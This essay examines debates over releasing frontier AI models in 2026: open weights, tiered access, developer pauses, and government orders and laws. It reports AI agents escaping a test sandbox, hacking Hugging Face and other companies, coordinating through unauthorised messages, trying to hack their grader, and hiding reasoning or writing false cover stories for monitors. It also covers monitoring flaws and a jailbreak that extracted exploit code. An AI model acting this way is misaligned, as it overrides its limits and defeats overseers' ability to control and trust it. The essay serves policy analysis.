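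Filtering also hurts defenders. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Those organisations need a model that is good at finding flaws, and the filtering makes K3.1 Pro worse at finding them.

### No way back, and tiered openness

Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro twelve days after launching the model on its own servers. If someone had discovered a dangerous ability during those twelve days, Moonshot could have shut the model off, but it can't do that now that the weights are public. Open-weight developers therefore need much stronger evidence of safety before a release than companies that can correct mistakes afterwards. Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of any catastrophe so far is poor evidence of safety, since earlier models were less capable.

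They propose tiered openness, in which a developer opens a model only as far as it can show is safe. Most models would remain free to download. If a frontier model exceeded an agreed danger threshold but would clearly help science, only researchers with checked credentials could download it. They compare this with UK Biobank, which gives approved scientists access to health data and requires them to protect it. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

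Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds with experts in fields such as biosecurity, and developers to support each release with a structured safety argument and evidence for it. They also call for research into technical protections, including making models resist harmful retraining and erasing dangerous knowledge from finished models. These methods are at an early stage.

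Tiered openness would replace an all-or-nothing choice with several more useful options, but the middle tier looks fragile because a single approved researcher could make the model permanently public by leaking its weights. A sandbox avoids that danger by keeping the weights with the developer, which makes it much closer to vetted access than to openness. For the strongest models, the proposal also brings back the gatekeeper that many supporters of open weights wanted to remove.

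### Where the critics disagree

The AI Futures argument depends on the public using frontier models, which doesn't require anyone to publish weights. Its exception for catastrophic misuse depends on a company keeping control of a model by serving it itself. A company that publishes weights can't apply the exception later, so it would have to recognise the first dangerous model before releasing it.

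Supporters of open weights can reply that general release does too little to counter concentrated power. A company that serves its model to the whole world can still raise the price, exclude a country or reserve some uses for itself. The export order that cut off Mythos 5 and Anthropic's attempt to keep customers from using its models for frontier AI research both support this argument.

They also disagree about competition. Supporters of open weights think it is good when a small company catches up by building on a published model. The AI Futures author thinks this is plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, because it speeds up AI development and leaves the leading company less time to be careful.

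Open weights don't show outsiders which models a developer uses internally either. Moonshot must have had a less restricted version of K3.1 Pro to obtain the score of 90.5%, and that version was better at hacking than the one it published. Outsiders can study the published model in detail, but that won't tell them whether Moonshot's employees still use the less restricted version.

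## The case for withholding a model until its developer can control it

The critics who want earlier releases worry about what companies do with their strongest models in private. Other people share that worry but want developers to withhold a model until they can keep it within its instructions and stop it quickly when it oversteps. Some of them think a developer shouldn't even train a model it can't control in these ways.

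Under this view, a developer would need positive evidence that it can control a model before releasing it. In an ordinary release, a company tests for dangers and goes ahead if it finds nothing too serious. Altman supported a strict version of this view at the UN Security Council in September 2026, saying that developers should not train AI systems without a strong case that the systems will stay under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

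Control here concerns misalignment more than misuse, since a model that obeys every instruction could still help a criminal. The case for withholding a model therefore relies mainly on examples of models doing things nobody told them to do.

### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its systems. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. It had deliberately made some of the tasks impossible. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass. They accessed limited data and several accounts, according to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение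 мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*.

OpenAI later counted about 700 agents, meaning copies of the models working on their own. The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way* reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found that the agents exchanged thousands of unauthorised messages to plan the attack.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the breach hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he was worried that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. A more capable group with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers,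 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier company to act as if the breach had happened to it.

Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta's Muse model hacked another company, and Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, KTVU reported. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

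Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that the break-ins at Anthropic happened during tests for which the company had switched off its models' usual cyber safeguards. They are therefore weak evidence of how often a model oversteps in ordinary work. But four leading companies failed to contain models during tests of a dangerous ability, when they had most reason to be careful. That supports Amodei's claim that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI. The forecast about the internet is a personal judgement, and the breach alone can't confirm it.

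### What employees told Axios

Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

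The sources partly blamed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and receives rewards for passing tests. A more capable model is better at finding ways to earn the reward without doing what the developer wanted, including bypassing safety measures.

Some of them wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, perhaps letting outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Others doubted that anyone could solve the control problem and wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

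OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment. After the breach at Hugging Face, the spokesperson's first point is a strong objection to keeping models internal permanently, which would also concentrate power in the way the AI Futures critics fear.

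Employees who discuss secret models with a reporter could lose their jobs, so their anonymity is understandable. More than two dozen sources are enough to show that the debate is real and isn't confined to one unhappy team, but not how common each opinion is, since worried employees are probably more willing to talk than contented ones. Readers also can't judge the claim that some models are impossible to control without knowing which model failed which test and how often. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* pointed out that Axios also included no response from executives to the charge about profits.

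Public evidence supports part of the account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the company had a model well ahead of its public ones. Pachocki had already written that OpenAI's models were becoming harder to monitor. Neither fact shows that control is impossible, and OpenAI's monitoring caught the model that got online in September.

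Many employees of AI companies have also made a milder request. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A saved copy of the list of signatories, also titled *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows 1,134 on 28 July, of whom 867 gave their names. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean influencing when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of ability.

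The letter is better evidence of widespread concern than the Axios report, because outsiders can count and identify most of the signatories. But someone could sign it while believing that every current model is safe to release, because it asks for the means to slow down and doesn't ask any company to withhold a model.

### Amodei's argument for slowing down

Amodei made a similar request in September, citing the breach at Hugging Face and drastically faster AI progress since about the summer. He attributed the faster progress mainly to companies using AI to build the next generation of AI. In the extreme form of this process, full recursive self-improvement, a model builds its successor without any human involvement. Amodei feared that even the early stages of this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

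Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because researchers couldn't have used the time well. Models then could not deceive people or act on their own in any significant way, so studying them to learn about the dangers of later models would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. Amodei believes an extra year or two of this research, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

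A comment in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* gave a more detailed list of uses for the time, including developing better methods for seeing how models work internally and stronger ways to control them, giving outside auditors practice, and making a large effort to automate alignment research.

This reasoning supports spending longer on existing models before building stronger ones. It fits less well with a complete halt to training, because researchers can study new kinds of misbehaviour only after someone has built a model that shows them. Supporters of a halt can answer that current models already provide years of work, and that a model too capable to contain is a poor subject for an experiment.

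Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

The essay's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came out on 30 November and outlined possible legislation. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. On safety, he added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

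Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build AI safely, or of why the company would notice if it couldn't. Mowshowitz also wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. Amodei and people who want to withhold models until their developers can control them differ mainly over what a company should do when it isn't sure whether it can build AI safely. Amodei would continue unless Anthropic came to believe that safe development was impossible, whereas they want it to stop until it can show that safe development is possible.

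### What Anthropic delayed in November

In the same essay, Amodei described several steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. News reports sometimes treated them as one, but Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* distinguished the three main ones.

| Measure | What Anthropic delays | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay of at least six weeks | Pretraining, the initial stage of training, of its next frontier model, moved from November to January | Enough progress on safety and security by January; otherwise Anthropic will extend it |
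| Hold on general release | Public launch of new frontier models | Better classifiers for detecting misuse |
| 14-day wait | Use of a newly trained model that advances the frontier in research on later models | The end of the 14 days, though safety work can begin once Anthropic approves the model for internal use |

Amodei said that no incident had caused Anthropic to delay training its latest AI model and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic is moving well over 100 people from work such as training to security, alignment and monitoring. It is also reviewing its training data and has set up restricted computing systems that make its most sensitive weights harder to steal. Smaller research projects continue.

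Anthropic is holding back general release for a different reason, which is that it can't yet stop people from misusing these models. Amodei wrote that the pause would last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which Anthropic had found were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company did not say that it had lost control of any of the models. The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic hasn't begun to pretrain, although Johnson's account suggested that the public launch was six weeks away. Customers also keep the models already on sale, including the versions of Mythos and Fable that Anthropic updated that autumn, as Scripps News noted.

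The essay also describes a decision closer to withholding a model for lack of control. Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model, restricting employees' access while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. The 14-day wait, which Anthropic describes as an experiment, also applies inside the company and gives researchers time to examine a model before it can influence its successors.

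Before these steps, Anthropic had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after the incidents it reported in July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Axios reported that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. That condition resembles what supporters of withholding want, although Anthropic both set the criteria and decided when its teams had met them.

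### OpenAI's pauses and proposed limits

OpenAI has paused training twice. In August it stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks, explaining that as models improve, "the risks associated with developing and testing them internally also grow" (quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). It strengthened its barriers and extended its monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models it watches, according to Profile.ru. These improvements proved insufficient, and a research model got online the following month, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

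During the second pause, OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some of the agents OpenAI used to test its research systems escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

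Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's monitoring earlier in the year. One could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes, The Straits Times reported. So the September pause produced improvements, but outsiders could not confirm that OpenAI was ready to resume.

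On 30 November OpenAI proposed two principles for the whole industry. One is to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with the limit able to rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The other principle is that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that they can monitor their models. OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future.

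The second principle is close to the case for withholding a model, and would apply while a company is still developing it. But OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments might play, according to the Greek site InfoCom. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity scores, the proposed basis for the thresholds, are hard to compare between companies and don't measure the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. A company could therefore stay within an agreed perplexity limit while its model became much more capable.

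### Rivals who keep going

Anthropic made the best-known argument against pausing alone in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds. It reasoned that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, PC Gamer reported. In June it called for a coordinated slowdown but still not for a unilateral pause, according to The Next Web. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, that proposal would work only if leading laboratories in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together and could verify that the others had stopped.

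Sceptics gained more evidence in the autumn. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that the leading companies would write the rules for frontier developers and shut out newcomers.

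Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China, including controls on chip exports, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He also expects careful companies to influence their rivals through what he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in the practice. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit outside evaluators, but Mowshowitz notes that neither company has given them the full access that the term "employee-like" suggests. He also regards Anthropic's standard as "woefully inadequate", and if he is right, rivals could match it and still be unsafe.

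How much rivals matter depends on the danger. If OpenAI had held back the models that broke into Hugging Face, that breach would not have happened, whatever anyone in China was doing. Competition from rivals is a much stronger objection to a long pause by one company, because a less careful developer could take the lead in the meantime.

### Exaggerated warnings and short delays

People in Silicon Valley have accused Amodei of exaggerating AI's dangers to promote Anthropic, and some critics have called its approach safety theatre. Amodei replied in 2025 that people could already verify some of the warnings and would have to wait to judge others, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Since then, models have broken into real companies during tests, so there is now some evidence for the danger of losing control of a model, though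 the warning about the whole internet is still only a prediction.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called such fears a distraction but said that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Huang accepts that some models would justify stopping, but he would wait for proof that they are dangerous, whereas supporters of withholding want developers to prove they can control a model before releasing it. Waiting is reasonable when the first accidents are likely to be small, as they have been so far, but it is much riskier if one failure could be catastrophic.

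Other critics say the companies are doing too little. Axios wrote of the pauses announced by September that "neither is stopping". OpenAI paused for two weeks and then for 11 days, and Anthropic's next model will start pretraining at least six weeks late. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. His reason explains how the delay may hurt Anthropic's competitive position, but it doesn't show whether six weeks is long enough to make the model safe.

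Short pauses can improve security. OpenAI found and repaired several escape routes in 11 days, and Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Understanding why models deceive their developers takes much longer. Amodei estimated that alignment research needs an extra year or two, far longer than Anthropic's six-week delay. Anthropic would have to repeat or greatly extend its delay, or persuade other companies to join it, to gain that much time.

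## The case for letting a public authority decide

Anthropic chose the length of its own delay, and in January it will judge for itself whether it has made enough progress. Supporters of public control object that most of the people at risk have no say in these decisions. If criminals use a new model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, even if they never bought anything from the company that built it. The company keeps the income from a release while other people bear much of the risk, so it has reason to accept more risk than they would.

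Courts can make a company pay for harm it causes through carelessness, but only after the harm is done, and a large enough disaster could cost more than the company owns. A rule that binds every developer keeps cautious ones from losing ground to less careful rivals, at least within one country. Amodei accepts much of this argument. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He also wants companies to stay liable for careless harm even when they have obeyed every safety law.

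This is a case for giving someone outside the company a say, but it doesn't settle how much. A government can demand information, test models, require audits or forbid a release.

### From disclosure to a power to block

The lightest option is to make companies disclose what they know and let them decide whether to release a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes this approach. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power. Such a developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally evades the company's oversight, and the developer must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary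 of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Disclosure helps only if the documents describe what a company does. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to satisfy SB 53 that is separate from the policy it actually follows. He doubts that any law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game.

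Voluntary testing before release gives officials their own evidence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their unreleased models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then. But a company can refuse a voluntary test, or release the model after a bad result.

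Developers cannot refuse an outside audit that the law requires. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require one. From 2028, large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in about seven months, so an annual audit may not cover some models until newer ones have replaced them.

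The strictest option is a power to block or withdraw a model, and the European Union's AI Act contains a version of it. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Developers that sign it also agree to assess risks during development and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the European market, but they don't need the office's approval. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine one that refuses.

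| Law | In force | Main duties | Did it apply to Mythos Preview in April 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Framework, report at release, summaries of internal risks, incident reports | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Framework, incident reports | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit | No |
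| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Only if Anthropic had put it on the European market |

SB 53 applied to Mythos Preview even though the public couldn't use it. The law counts giving a model to outside organisations as deployment, unless those organisations are mainly helping to develop or evaluate it. Whether the EU's AI Act applied is less clear. All of Glasswing's outside launch partners were American companies, so Anthropic could argue in April that it had not put the model on the European market. In June, Glasswing added partners in more than 15 countries, and if any were in the EU, that argument became harder to make. Either way, the Commission could not yet enforce the Act. No law in the table required Anthropic to ask permission before giving the model to its partners, or would have stopped it from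 selling the model to everyone.

Amodei describes the three state laws as transparency legislation, which Anthropic supported while the dangers were still hard to define. According to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI has proposed creating a national framework by writing recent and pending state laws into federal law, a method it calls "reverse federalism".

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

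In June 2026 the United States government blocked two AI models, apparently using a law meant for exports. The country had no law written for blocking a dangerous model.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and other testers had spent a combined total of thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Officials reportedly raised no objection when Anthropic told them of its plans, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

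On Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

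The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass had exposed nothing special, because weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code. Anthropic argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard were applied generally.

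A jailbreak can succeed without doing much harm because of how the safeguards are designed. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block dangerous requests and also many that are probably harmless, such as some routine searches for flaws. This "safety margin" was much wider for Fable than for earlier models. If a jailbreak gets a request in this margin past the classifiers, the user receives an answer that Anthropic meant to block but that a defender might routinely get from another model. Anthropic placed the Amazon finding in this category.

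If that is right, the marginal risk was close to zero. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it badly wanted its product back. The comparison also covers only the flaws in the report. Although a weaker model succeeded on those easy flaws, the same trick might have gotten more out of Fable on harder ones. Officials who had just learned of a bypass could reasonably want the model offline while someone checked.

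The order they used was poorly suited to that purpose. A ban on foreigners, taken literally, would have left an American criminal free to use the same jailbreak. The order also covered Mythos 5, although the report concerned Fable's safeguards and Mythos was already restricted to approved partners. The legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about sales of computer chips to China, but never one this broad about an AI model.

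Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends those requests to Opus 4.8 instead. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that their talks had made "significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to working with officials on standards for security assessments, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

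Anthropic announced several commitments alongside the lifting but did not call them conditions of it. Before releasing a model that advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, and technical staff to help. It will report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, share its threat reports before publication, and set aside computing power for government research. It will work towards a voluntary standard for all frontier developers.

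Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first two. Such a scale would have given both sides something definite to argue about on 12 June. But the companies drafting it also sell the models it would be applied to, so a government would have reason to set its own threshold for acting.

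The order did push Anthropic to close a gap in Fable's safeguards. But if other models could do the same work, it is doubtful that closing the gap made anyone safer. Honest programmers also now face more false alarms.

### Twenty approved customers for GPT-5.6

Before the order was lifted, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

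OpenAI complied on 26 June. About 20 companies got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and the officials responded. OpenAI had been showing the government the model for about a month and had expected a staged release, but not one in which officials approved each customer.

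OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks. It also thought the danger was smaller than the restriction implied. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had found the beginnings of an exploit but not produced a working one. OpenAI accepted the limits because it saw them as the quickest way to a broad release while the government worked out a repeatable process.

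CAISI ran further tests, with OpenAI's technical experts available in Washington, and GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how to release their models. Yet Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick as having written a week earlier that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

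Anthropic was under a legal order, while OpenAI had only received a request. But the request came two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused.

### A secret framework and a voluntary accord

Both companies were dealing with a process that the government had announced but not yet built. President Trump had signed *Executive Order 14409* on 2 June (Federal Register, 2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft he had refused to sign in May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Trump credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation in the opening section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and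 Security*.

Under the order, a developer may give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it. A classified process determines which models have hacking skills advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) points out that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licences or require approval for AI models. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic.

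The administration finished the detailed framework by early August and discussed it with companies, but officials would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The standards were still confidential in September. Nobody has to publish the result of a review, or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether a participating company could still share a model with foreign governments.

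The order defines covered models in terms of cybersecurity, so a review based on that definition could miss the kind of misalignment that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

Trump's next step relied more on the companies. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord makes each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

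The signatories promised four layers of checks. First, a company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and has controls to stop them from helping with cyber, biological and chemical attacks or breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that those controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

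The Accord creates no legal duties, though it says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. None of the Accord's four layers gives the government a role in a model's release. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), saw the Accord as a move away from the government reviews set up in June.

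The companies have since agreed to dates. They are to have internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of 2026, and the committee overseeing the checks should meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Outsiders will at least be able to tell whether this has happened. But the company still decides whether a serious finding by an auditor would keep a model off the market.

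### The comparison with aviation

Amodei wants binding rules modelled on those for aircraft. An aircraft maker can't sell a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design, and the agency can ground every aircraft of that design if a danger appears later. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes outside testing of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

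Sceptics have a good answer to part of this argument. Semafor's *View* points out that air travel became safe over decades, as engineers and regulators learned from crashes, and that few people expect a test to certify an AI model as "safe" in the same sense. People who fear losing control of AI altogether think learning from accidents would be too dangerous. Governments can ground aircraft, and they can likewise make a company switch off a model like Fable, but they can't do that with a model whose weights are public.

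So aviation is a better guide to who should decide than to how well they could decide. It shows that an independent body can delay a profitable product and that an industry can thrive when a regulator has that power. Amodei expects the comparison to stop fitting. He thinks that if models become a danger to humanity as a whole, weapons-grade nuclear material may be a closer match and governments may need harsher measures.

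By November, Anthropic's CEO wanted the rules to cover training and internal use as well as release. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises his five principles for legislation. Under them, a company planning a model much stronger than its last would have to assess the risks when it starts training, again when its employees start using the model, and again at general release. It would also have to make serious incidents public. A government agency or approved auditor would test the model, and independent evaluators with access close to an employee's would check the company's safety work.

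The company would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve a successor, and the agency could extend the wait. Officials could stop the model's training or use if it reached a given level of ability without safety and security to match, or, under a procedure set in advance, if the tests found an unacceptable risk.

Anthropic voluntarily ran a 24-hour alignment test before giving staff wide access to Mythos Preview. Under the five principles, the law would have required a risk assessment and barred Anthropic from using the model to work on its successors for at least two months. Officials could also have stopped the internal use, which answers much of the complaint that checks at release come too late.

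Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, which would preserve laws like Illinois's.

### Who would check the authority

The June episode gave opponents of government control their strongest argument. Officials can decide which companies reach the market and which customers they may serve, with no published criteria and no appeal. Roytburg and Nolan reported that Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, complained of an informal licensing system without consistent rules or firm limits on state power.

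Such a system creates a real risk of favouritism. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security noted speculation that the June order was aimed at the company for that reason. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens that suspicion without disproving it. Companies choose their customers too, as Anthropic did with Glasswing, but only a rejection by the government leaves a customer with no other company to try.

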